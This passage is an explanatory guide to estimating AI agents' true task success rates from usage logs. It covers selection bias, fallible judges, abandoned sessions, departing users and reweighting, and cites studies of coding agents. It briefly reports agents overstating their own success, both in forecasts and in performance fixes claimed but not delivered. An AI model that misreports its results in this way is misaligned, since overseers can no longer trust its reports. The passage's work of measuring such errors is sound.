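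Having the agent predict its own success would save users effort, but its forecasts can't replace theirs, because users decided which tasks to delegate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Overconfident forecasts might still rank tasks correctly, so an analyst could add them to the recorded facts. To find out whether users knew something that they didn't record, the firm would have to run the agent on a random sample of the tasks users kept for themselves.

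## Check what was recorded as success

A correction for selection carries over any errors in judging whether delegated tasks succeeded. Suppose a language model graded the example log, passing 95% of the tasks the agent had completed and 30% of those it had failed. The recorded success rate would be about 82.3%, 2 points above the true 80.4%. If the analyst removed selection completely by running the agent on all 1,000 tasks and grading them with the same model, the recorded rate would be 69.7%, almost 9 points above the true 61%. The error grows because the full list contains a larger share of failures, and the model passes 30% of them.

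### What each measure counts

Most logs record success in one of four ways. The last applies to pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject.

| Measure | What it counts | What it wrongly counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's verdict | Transcripts in which the user seems to get what they wanted | Work that looks finished but fails in use | Success that comes after the transcript ends |
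| Passing tests | Code that passes the available tests | Faults that no test covers | Correct solutions the tests didn't allow for |
| User acceptance | Output the user keeps or doesn't object to | Errors the user didn't notice | Good work the user drops for other reasons |
| Merged pull request | Changes that maintainers add to the project | Changes nobody checked, or that a reviewer repaired | Good changes that duplicate others or lapse |

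Tests can be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents couldn't respond to feedback, so they might have produced acceptable code with another try. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail them.

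Whether a user accepts a result depends heavily on the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to look for failures in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations. It found failures in 24% of conversations with the least skilled users, but 85.6% of those failures were invisible, meaning the conversation appeared to end well. For the most skilled users, 64% of conversations had failures, and 22.1% of those failures were invisible. A log that counted only visible failures would show them in about 3% of the least skilled users' conversations and 50% of the most skilled users'. Skilled users bring harder tasks, so they may well see more failures, but the log would greatly exaggerate the difference.

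A log may also omit a model's verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automatic quality check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judging model flagged suspected bugs in 125, yet the check passed all 220. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the model's notes and scores. An analyst should find out what sets the "success" field in a log before assuming that it records a judgement of the work.

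### One set of sessions, two success rates

The definition of success can change a rate by much more than selection does in the example log. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and classified the user as having succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at their goal, or as having no clear goal. Anthropic counts a session as a "judged" success if the model classified the user as having succeeded. A "verified" success also requires at least one hard sign, such as a matching commit (a saved code change), a passing test suite or the user's explicit confirmation. The success rates leave out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

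Users whom the model rated intermediate or above reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, and at least partial success in 91% to 92%. For novices, the rates were 15% and 77%. Someone could therefore quote Claude Code's success rate for experienced users as about 30% or over 90%. The higher figure includes sessions where the user got only part of what they wanted. The lower figure excludes good work that left no hard evidence, and 27% of sessions went on planning, exploring, data analysis or prose, which often produce nothing to commit or test.

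Verified success also depends on users' habits. Managers had a slightly higher rate than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Habits could also explain part of the gap between novices and experts. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for checks also produce more of the evidence that counts towards verified success.

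Anthropic classed a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended this way, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. This is a rough measure of giving up, since a failed planning session produces no code even if the user persists to the end. An analyst still has to decide whether such sessions count. In troubled sessions, novices had at least partial success 60% of the time, and users rated intermediate or above about 80%. Dropping the abandoned sessions would raise these rates to roughly 74% and 86%, hiding much of the difference. (Attempts that never enter the record are a separate problem.)

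### Why maintainers merge or reject

Maintainers' decisions about pull requests often have little to do with whether the agent succeeded, even though a merge means that a person accepted the work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 pull requests that agents had written for popular open-source projects. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% showed a clear agent failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the 364 merged ones, 15.4% needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the rest the reviewer changed the code directly.

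The sample came from 9,799 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 63%. Assuming the sample's percentages hold for all 9,799, excluding workflow closures gives a success rate of 71% if every unexplained rejection was an agent failure, and 85% if none was. Counting merges that needed human help as failures would lower the 71% to 60%. Whether to count them as failures depends on how much help the definition of capability allows. Comparing agents by merge rate is also risky, because clear failures made up 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for the coding agent Devin, whose pull requests were more often closed for workflow reasons.

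Acceptance also varies with how often a project has merged agents' work before. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software more efficient. Of those that received a decision, maintainers merged 33% in projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. The relationship held after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and the kind of inefficiency. It may still partly reflect quality, because agents could do better work in some projects and have more of it merged there. But many merges involved little visible checking. When developers merged their own agent's work, they did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, nearly always without a comment.

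Qi and colleagues also ran some of the code. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse. Of 23 rejected fixes, 6 delivered what the agent had claimed. The researchers selected and tested the two groups differently, so these figures aren't general error rates for merging, but they do show that maintainers merged some fixes that failed and rejected some that worked.

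The meaning of a merge can also change over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. If this made reviewers stricter, a steady merge rate over that period could hide an improvement in the agents.

### Correct for a fallible judge

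An analyst who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can work back from the recorded success rate to the true one. The judge may be a model, a test suite or a person. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it rejects. The recorded successes are a mixture of real successes and failures that the judge wrongly passed:

recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

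Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed for medicine:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an observed success rate of 80.4% corrects to (0.804 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 77.5%. This judge overstates success when the true rate is below about 86%. Above that it understates success, because failures are so rare that it rejects more successful tasks than it passes failed ones.

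The error rates usually come from a sample that people have checked by hand, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges. Suppose the sample has 80 successes, of which the judge passed 76, and 20 failures, of which it rejected 14. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) has a formula that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 88% for the corrected rate. The interval for the uncorrected rate is much narrower, about 77% to 84%, because it ignores the judge's errors. Much of the added uncertainty comes from estimating specificity from only 20 failures.

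The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge passes successes and failures almost equally often. It can also give impossible rates if the estimated error rates are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one set of films rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In a more extreme case, the coffee agent's quality check reported no failures at all, so the correction can't recover the true rate, as Zhang and colleagues note.

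A judge's error rates measured on one agent's work may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's answers but only 1.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the worse one look better, and in one comparison the confidence interval for the difference between the models lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

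A judge that errs more on hard tasks can distort the estimated success rate for each kind of task even when the overall rate is right. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successes on all tasks, but rejects 90% of failures on routine tasks and only 50% on hard ones. Across the delegated tasks in the example log, its specificity would be 68%, and the correction would return the true overall success rate of 80.4%. But applying the same 68% to each kind of task separately would give success rates of 84% for routine tasks and 69% for hard ones, when the true rates are 88% and 56%. An analyst who then gave hard tasks more weight, to match their share of the full list, would carry this error into the capability estimate.

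To avoid this, the analyst should estimate the judge's error rates for each kind of task and correct each success rate before combining them. Edwards and colleagues show that reweighting can come before correction only if the error rates don't depend on the features used for weighting. Human reviewers' judgments may need correcting too. *From Alarms to Probabilities* reports a blind test of very hard cases in which reviewers wrongly flagged 58% of normal recordings from industrial machines. It assumes a rate of 5% to 10% for clear recordings. Correcting each kind of task separately requires more checking, though, because each kind needs enough known failures.

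### When people check only some outputs

People tend to check the outputs that already look wrong, which distorts estimates of how often the judge errs. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with cancer scans, and the same numbers can be applied to an agent's outputs. Suppose a judge passes 400 of 500 outputs and flags the other 100 as failures. People check 75 of the flagged outputs and find 50 real failures. They also check 40 of the passed outputs and find 5. Among the outputs they checked, the judge caught 50 of 55 failures, or 91%, and passed 35 of 60 successes, or 58%.

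Begg and Greenes's correction scales each checked group up to its full size. Two-thirds of the checked flagged outputs were failures, which implies about 67 failures among all 100 flagged outputs. One in eight of the checked passed outputs was a failure, which implies 50 among all 400. The judge therefore flagged about 67 of 117 failures, or 57%, and passed 350 of 383 successes, or 91%. The estimated success rate is 383 out of 500, or 77%. Putting the uncorrected error rates into Rogan and Gladen's formula would have given a success rate of 144%, which is impossible.

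The method assumes that, among outputs given the same verdict by the judge, whether an output is checked is unrelated to whether it really succeeded. This assumption fails if reviewers check passed outputs only when something seems suspicious. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend recording everything that might influence who gets checked, so that the correction can account for it, but no one can tell from the data whether an influence was left out. A firm can avoid the problem by choosing outputs to check at random within each verdict.

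Even a random sample must be large enough to find some of the failures the judge missed. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding two failures among the 40 passed outputs instead of five would raise the estimated share of failures the judge catches from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Checking more of the passed outputs gives a steadier estimate, although most of them will be fine.

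The checks also need to be equally thorough for flagged and passed work. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive got an X-ray, while most of the others got a follow-up phone call. A firm does something similar if it reviews flagged code line by line but treats passed code as correct unless a customer complains. Some failures in the passed code will go unnoticed, and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

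From here on, we again assume that every outcome recorded in the example log is correct.

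## Correct for abandoned sessions and departed users

Grading outcomes correctly only helps with attempts that are still in the log. The log can be missing the outcome of a delegated task because the user discarded the result before it was recorded, abandoned the session midway, or stopped using the agent. Failures usually lead to all three more often than successes do. In the example log, the agent failed 88 of the 450 delegated tasks. If users had deleted half of those failed attempts before they were recorded, the log would show 362 successes in 406 attempts, an observed success rate of 89.2% instead of 80.4%.

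### Attempts discarded before they are logged

Public data on coding agents shows that leaving out early losses can reverse a ranking. Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 October and found that users had merged 84.2% of all pull requests from OpenAI's Codex (1.6 million of 1.9 million) and 61.5% of those from GitHub's Copilot (152,000 of 247,000). PRarena, the tracker his post is about, also calculates a rate that excludes drafts, which are pull requests not yet marked as ready for review. On that measure Copilot was ahead, with 92.7% (125,018 of 134,850) against 87.9% for Codex (1,356,748 of 1,543,792), according to SourcePulse's *PRarena*.

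The order changes because the two agents open pull requests at different stages. According to a second tracker, Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, Copilot opens a draft without asking anyone, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved it. A Codex user who dislikes the result can therefore drop it before anything appears on GitHub, whereas a Copilot user leaves a draft behind. If Copilot's 92.7% also applied to the 247,000 Copilot requests Willison counted, about 83,000 of them, or a third, were drafts.

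Leaving out drafts doesn't make the comparison fair, because users decide whether a draft is ready after seeing the work. Suppose users assign 100 tasks to each of two equally good agents, and each agent does acceptable work on 60. The first agent opens a draft pull request for every task, and users mark 65 as ready and merge 60 of those. The second shows its work privately, and users open pull requests for 68 tasks and merge 60. The second agent's merge rate is 88%. The first agent's is 60% if we count all its pull requests, but 92% if we leave out the ones that stayed drafts.

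A fair comparison would measure merges as a share of the tasks users assigned, which GitHub doesn't record for Codex. Codex's lead in Willison's count would disappear if every Copilot task produced a draft pull request and Codex users privately dropped 27% of their tasks without opening one. Both agents would then have had 61.5% of assigned tasks merged.

There is some evidence that users screened much of the agents' code before opening pull requests. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Among merged requests, the median time from opening to merging was half a minute for Codex and 24 minutes for people. Nobody can review much code in half a minute, so either users had reviewed Codex's code before opening the request or the changes were so simple that they needed little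 review. Codex's changes were smaller than those of the other agents, which fits the second explanation, but both may be true.

Logicstar leaves out pull requests that are still open, because they have neither succeeded nor failed yet. Popescu and colleagues count them, because an agent may have taken up developers' effort without solving the problem. The choice matters more for Copilot than for Codex, because 19% of Copilot's requests in Logicstar's data were open, compared with 7% of Codex's.

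Counting open pull requests in the total also affects the merge rates from AIDev, a dataset that many researchers use. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) studied the dataset's 33,596 pull requests from popular projects and included open ones in the total. Users had merged 82.6% of the requests from Codex, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from Copilot. These rates were published after the trackers' figures but don't cover a more recent period, because the dataset stops on 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*).

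| Pull requests counted | Codex merged | Copilot merged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to 1 October 2025 | 84.2% | 61.5% | Willison |
| All since 15 May 2025 | 86.6% | 62.5% | Calculated from Logicstar |
| Only those merged or closed | 93.4% | 77.4% | Logicstar |
| Only those ready for review | 87.9% | 92.7% | SourcePulse |
| All in popular projects, up to 1 August 2025 | 82.6% | 43.0% | Nachuma and Zibran |

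In the AIDev data, the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. A Copilot request opened on the last day was therefore much more likely than a Codex request to still be open when data collection ended. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving every request the same amount of time. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counts a pull request as merged only if it was merged within 7 days. Hua collected the data four weeks after the newest request, so every request had the full 7 days.

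A firm with its own log can avoid most of these difficulties by recording each task when the user assigns it. If the log records tasks only later, the firm can look for missing attempts in other records. In the example workplace, the 44 deleted failures would appear in the ticket tracker as tickets assigned to the agent with no result. Bills for the agent's computing time may also include sessions that are missing from the log.

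Repeated attempts also need a counting rule. If a user runs the agent three times on one ticket and keeps the only good result, the agent succeeded on one task out of one, but on one attempt out of three. Either rate can be a sensible measure of capability if its definition states how many attempts the agent gets. Unless the log records all three attempts, readers can't tell whether a success rate calculated from it is per task or per attempt.

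### Sessions abandoned midway

When a user abandons a session, the log contains the start of an attempt but not its outcome. Some users leave because the agent keeps repeating a mistake. Others are called to a meeting, or have already copied the line of code they needed. Since novices give up on troubled sessions more readily than experienced users, how an analyst treats abandoned sessions also affects comparisons between the two groups.

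Suppose users had abandoned 80 of the 450 sessions in the example log, and that the agent would have completed 36 of those tasks and failed 44 if left to run. The other 370 sessions include 326 successes, so dropping the abandoned sessions gives a success rate of 88.1%. Counting them all as failures gives 326 out of 450, or 72.4%. The true rate is 80.4%, about 8 points from either figure. Counting abandoned sessions as failures may suit a manager who wants to know how often delegation succeeded, but it underestimates how often the agent would have completed the task if left to run.

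The firm can find out by resuming some of the sessions. It would need to save the state of each session, including the conversation and the files, then pick 20 of the 80 at random and let the agent continue. If the agent completes 9 of the 20, the firm can estimate that the agent would have completed 45% of the 80, or 36 tasks. Adding these to the 326 recorded successes brings the rate back to 80.4%, with a margin of error of about 4 points because the sample is small.

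Someone must give the agent the same kind of help the original user would have given, which is difficult if that user knew the project well. The definition of capability should also include a time limit. If the user closed the laptop after one hour and the agent would have finished after six, the agent has failed only if the firm's limit is shorter than six hours.

### Users who leave

When a user leaves, the log also misses any tasks they would have brought later. In a March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Because they might have brought easier tasks, Anthropic also compared users within the same narrow category of task, such as valuing a company, and the difference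 fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

One explanation is that people learn to use Claude better. Anthropic favours this explanation but warns of "an inherent survivorship bias", because the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Those who stayed may be the ones whose tasks suit it. Early users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic argues that its controls rule out simple versions of these alternatives, such as longer-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. But tasks in the same category, such as company valuations, can be easy or hard, and a user whose valuations Claude handles well has more reason to stay. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded, so the comparison depends on its errors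 being similar for both groups.

An invented example shows how departures alone can make the success rate rise. Of 1,000 new users, half have tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time, and half have tasks that it completes 40% of the time. Users have a 50% chance of quitting after each failure and never quit after a success. The agent doesn't change, and users don't get better at working with it. The table shows the expected values.

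| Task | Users with 80% success | Users with 40% success | Success rate among users still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 | 60.0% |
| Second | 450 | 350 | 62.5% |
| Fourth | 365 | 172 | 67.2% |
| Seventh | 266 | 59 | 72.7% |

Users in the first group have a 90% chance of staying after each task, compared with 70% in the second. After six tasks, about 53% of the first group and 12% of the second remain. The success rate has risen by almost 13 points because the mix of users has changed.

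Much weaker selection than this would produce Anthropic's 4-point difference. With the same two groups, users with 80% success would only need to be one and a half times as likely to stay as the others. They would then make up 60% of the longer-standing users instead of 50%. Survivorship could therefore explain the whole difference, but without data on the people who left, nobody can tell whether it does.

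Following the same people over time can create the opposite error. Of the 325 users who remain for a seventh task, 83% succeeded on their first, because many users whose first task failed had already left. An analyst who compared the remaining users' first and seventh tasks would see success fall from 83% to 73% and might conclude that the agent had got worse. Using only the first task from all 1,000 users gives the correct 60%, but in real logs this measures only beginners.

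### Give more weight to users who nearly left

Biostatisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They call it censoring when observation stops before an outcome is known, and one way to correct for it is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, in which each person who stays also represents similar people who left. In a usage log, if a user had a one in four chance of remaining, the analyst counts that user four times, once for themselves and three times for the similar users who, on average, left.

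1. Decide what counts as leaving, for example bringing no task for 30 days. Users who joined too recently to have reached a seventh task haven't left, so restrict the analysis to people who joined early enough.
2. For each task, estimate the probability that the user came back with another one, given everything the log had recorded about that user by then. In the example, all users returned after a success and half returned after a failure. With real data, an analyst would usually fit a regression that also includes the kind of task, the date and the user's earlier results.
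3. For each user who is still there, multiply these probabilities. A user with three failures in six tasks had a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, chance of staying throughout.
4. Give each user a weight, w, equal to 1 divided by that probability. The user with three failures gets a weight of 8.
5. Divide the total weight of the users who succeeded on the next task by the total weight of all users who attempted it.

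The second task in the example shows why this works. Of the 800 users who attempt it, 600 succeeded on their first task. They have a weight of 1 and complete 400 of their second tasks. The other 200 failed on their first task but stayed. They have a weight of 2 and complete 100. The unweighted success rate is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%, and the weighted rate is

(400 + 2 × 100) / (600 + 2 × 200) = 600/1,000 = 60%.

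The 200 users who stayed after a failure are a fair sample of the 400 who had one, because both groups were equally likely to leave then. Counting each of the 200 twice restores the original mix. The same calculation on the seventh task also gives 60% on average.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few unlucky users who stayed. By the seventh task, a user with five failures has a weight of 32. The 325 remaining users provide only as much information as about 101 equally weighted users would, using the standard approximation (Σw)²/Σw². The margin of error is about 10 points for the weighted rate, compared with 5 for the unweighted one. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce this uncertainty, but that brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 8, the seventh-task estimate would be 64% on average.

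The method also needs some users to stay after every kind of history. If everyone quits after two failures in a row, no users with that history remain to be weighted, so the method cannot correct for their absence.

More seriously, the weights work only if the log records what makes people leave. Suppose the log records every failure on the first six tasks as a success, because it looks like one when the session ends. Users discover the faults a week later, and each discovery gives them a one-half chance of quitting. The firm checks the true outcomes of all the seventh tasks by hand. The same people leave as before, and those who remain succeed on 73% of their seventh tasks. But they all have records of six successes, so they get the same weight, and the weighted rate is also 73%, while the true rate for the original users is still 60%.

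If the log recorded half of the failures immediately and users discovered the other half later, weights based on the full recorded history would give about 67%, removing roughly half of the error. To do better, the firm could link each session to later bug reports and reverted code changes. It could also ask people why they left. Some will have left because the agent finished the only job they had for it. If such departures are common and the log doesn't record the reason, the success rate among the remaining users may be too low.

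Even when these weights work perfectly, they recover only the results users would have had if nobody had left. Correcting for tasks that users never delegated requires separate weights.

### Wald's missing aircraft

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem for the US military. He wanted to estimate how likely a hit was to bring down an aircraft, but he had hit counts only for the aircraft that returned. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego explained his method in a 1984 article, *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*.

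In one of Wald's numerical examples, 400 aircraft fly a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 don't return. Wald assumed that enemy hits had brought down all 20, and that an aircraft had the same probability, q, of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. An aircraft that returned with two hits therefore had a probability of q² of surviving them, and represents 1/q² aircraft. Altogether, the returning aircraft with hits must represent all 80 that were hit, including the 20 that were lost:

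32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

This gives q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing an aircraft down. The terms 1/q, 1/q² and so on are weights like those in the user example. There, an analyst can directly estimate a user's chance of staying, because the log includes the failure just before each departure. Wald had no record of the hits on the lost aircraft, so he needed his assumptions and the number lost to work out q.

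People usually tell the story as advice to put armour where the returning aircraft have no holes, which also requires knowing where enemy fire lands. Suppose the engines receive 25% of all hits but only 15% of the hits on returning aircraft, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 85%. If each hit lands independently of the others, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.15/0.25 × 0.85, or 51%. Without the 25% figure, the lack of engine holes might just mean that few shots hit the engines.

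A firm may know how many users left, just as the military knew how many aircraft were missing, but it's harder to defend the claim that failures drove them all away, since users also leave when they change jobs or budgets get cut. Even in Wald's example, the estimate depends on why aircraft were lost. If mechanical trouble had brought down 5 of the 20 missing aircraft before they were hit, the estimated chance of a hit bringing down an aircraft would fall from 15% to 12%. A single probability of quitting after each failure would also be too simple, because users may react more strongly to a second failure than to the first, or put up with failures on unimportant tasks.

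### Signs that failures are missing

If a log contains mostly work that has already passed a user's own check, its success rate may hardly change when users switch agents. For example, Hua followed 297 developers, who had been using Claude Fable 5 for most of the pull requests they made with Claude. When a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, they mostly switched to Opus 4.8, an older model that scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Their merge rate was only 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

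Hua's main explanation is that the older model could already do the tasks that developers delegate. It's also possible that the older model failed more often and developers fixed or discarded its failures before opening a pull request. Developers didn't open fewer requests during the suspension, which suggests that any extra failures took up little of their time, but the number of requests doesn't show how many attempts each one took. Over 90% of their requests had been merged before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate couldn't have risen much under either explanation.

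Other signs are easier to check in an ordinary log, though most of them can also have innocent causes:

- People accept the work almost immediately. In a curated set of agents' pull requests, 57.7% of the merged ones had been merged within six minutes, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). For merged requests that received a review or comment, the median was 2.2 hours. Quick acceptance may mean that someone had already checked the work, that it was trivial or that nobody checked it at all.
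- The person who delegated the task also decides whether it enters the record. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else.
- Other records contain more attempts than the log does. Tickets assigned to the agent without a result and bills for unlogged sessions are the most direct evidence of missing attempts, and they show how many are missing.
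- Users' last tasks fail more often than their other tasks. In the example with 1,000 users, everyone who left did so straight after a failure, while only 35% of all tasks up to the seventh failed.
- Success rises the longer users stay, but new users do no better on their first tasks than earlier users did on theirs. A better agent should usually help newcomers too, so the rise probably comes from users learning or from the less successful ones leaving. If many users leave soon after a failure, departures are likely to explain at least part of it.

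## Reweight by recorded task features

Even if a usage log records every attempt and outcome correctly, it covers only the tasks users delegated. If the firm's ticket tracker also lists the tasks users kept for themselves, with some of their features, an analyst can calculate the agent's success rate for each kind of task and average the rates, weighting each by that kind's share of the full list. This works if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among tasks with the same recorded features, whether a user delegated a task is unrelated to whether the agent would succeed at it.

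### Weight each kind of task by its share of the list

Statisticians call the kinds of task strata. If the list has N tasks, of which N_x are of kind x, and the agent completed a share p_x of the delegated tasks of that kind, the estimate is

capability = sum over all kinds of (N_x / N) × p_x.

In the example log, the agent completed 300 of 340 delegated routine tasks (88.2%) and 62 of 110 hard ones (56.4%). Routine tasks make up 60% of the list, so the estimate is

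0.6 × 88.2% + 0.4 × 56.4% = 75.5%.

The observed success rate was 80.4% and the true rate is 61%. Weighting removes about 5 of the 19.4 points of error, the part that arose because users delegated a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hard ones. The rest remains because users also acted on impressions that nobody recorded. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this remaining error, so its range of about 71% to 80% excludes the true rate.

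If the firm had recorded users' impressions before they chose, the analyst could have used all four kinds of task:

0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 61%.

The labels are unnecessary, because weighting only by whether a task looked promising also gives 61%. Half the tasks on the list looked promising, and the agent completed 86% of the delegated tasks that did and 36% of those that didn't. Recording the one thing that guided users' choices is therefore more useful than recording a dozen features that didn't.

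For the kept tasks, this method requires only the number of each kind. If the tracker has no labels, someone can label a random sample of tickets. With 100 tickets, the estimated share of routine tasks would have a margin of error of about 10 points. An error of that size would move the capability estimate by only about 3 points, because the success rates for routine and hard tasks differ by 32. The labels must mean the same thing for delegated and kept tasks and describe what people knew before choosing. If developers relabel tickets as hard after the agent fails on them, the routine tasks will look easier for the agent than they are.

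### Task types in agents' pull requests

Maintainers accept some types of agent-written changes much more often than others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset, each with at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. At those rates, a team that delegates four documentation tasks for every new feature would have 79% of its changes accepted, and a team with the opposite mix would have 69%. Reweighting both teams' logs to the same task mix would remove this difference.

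Task mix explains almost none of the difference between agents, however. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports the number of pull requests and the acceptance rate for each agent and type of task, using 33,549 requests from the same dataset. By these figures, with Codex's mix of tasks, Copilot's acceptance rate would have been 42.6% instead of 43.0%, still 40 points below Codex's. Copilot had a larger share of bug fixes, but its acceptance rates for bug fixes (42%) and new features (38%) were similar.

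The way pull requests entered the sample mattered far more. The filters that Pinna and colleagues applied kept 44% of Copilot's requests but only 9% of Codex's, which rarely attract comments. Codex led Copilot by 10 points in the filtered sample, compared with 40 in the larger one. For changes to test code, the filters even reversed the ranking, with Devin beating Codex by 65% to 60% in the filtered sample but losing by 50% to 84% in the larger one. Weighting by task type can't correct for this selection, because the selection happens within each type. Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-standing users within narrow task categories has the same weakness.

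### Weight individual tasks

With many recorded features, most kinds of task would contain only a few examples. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this by estimating e(X), the chance that users delegate a task with features X. The analyst fits a model, often a logistic regression, to every task on the list, with delegation as the outcome. Each delegated task then counts 1/e(X) times:

capability = (1/N) × sum over delegated tasks of Y / e(X).

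Weighting also corrected for departing users, but here it accounts for tasks that users kept for themselves. If the analyst has only the routine and hard labels, each routine task gets a weight of 600/340, or 1.76, and each hard task 400/110, or 3.64. The 362 recorded successes then represent about 755 successes among 1,000 tasks, or 75.5% again.

A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead of by N. According to Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, this often makes the estimate less variable, at the cost of a small bias. They also derive the error that results from using the wrong chances. For a success rate, it is

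error = average over all tasks of Y × (true chance / estimated chance − 1).

Users delegated 80% of the promising hard tasks, but an estimate based only on the labels gives every hard task a 27.5% chance of being delegated. Weighting therefore counts successes on promising hard tasks about 2.9 times as much as it should, and successes on unpromising ones only about a third as much.

Doubly robust estimation combines these weights with a second model, m(X), which predicts the agent's chance of success from the recorded features:

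capability = (1/N) × sum over all tasks of [m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)].

The first term predicts success for every task on the list, including those users kept for themselves. The second term corrects those predictions using the errors on delegated tasks, where D is 1. The estimate is right on average if either model is right.

For example, suppose the firm has recorded users' impressions and the analyst knows the true delegation chances, but predicts an 80% success rate for every task. The agent completed 344 of the 400 promising tasks users delegated, 24 more than predicted, and 18 of the 50 other tasks they delegated, 22 fewer than predicted. Dividing each difference by the chance of delegation gives a correction of 24/0.8 − 22/0.1, or −190 successes per 1,000 tasks, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 61%. Conversely, if the analyst correctly predicts the success rate for each of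 the four kinds of task but wrongly assumes that users delegate every task 45% of the time, the prediction errors cancel out within each kind and the estimate is again 61%.

The name "doubly robust" can suggest more protection than the method gives. If the analyst has only the labels, both models are wrong in the same way, and the estimate is 75.5%.

### Check that users delegate every kind of task sometimes

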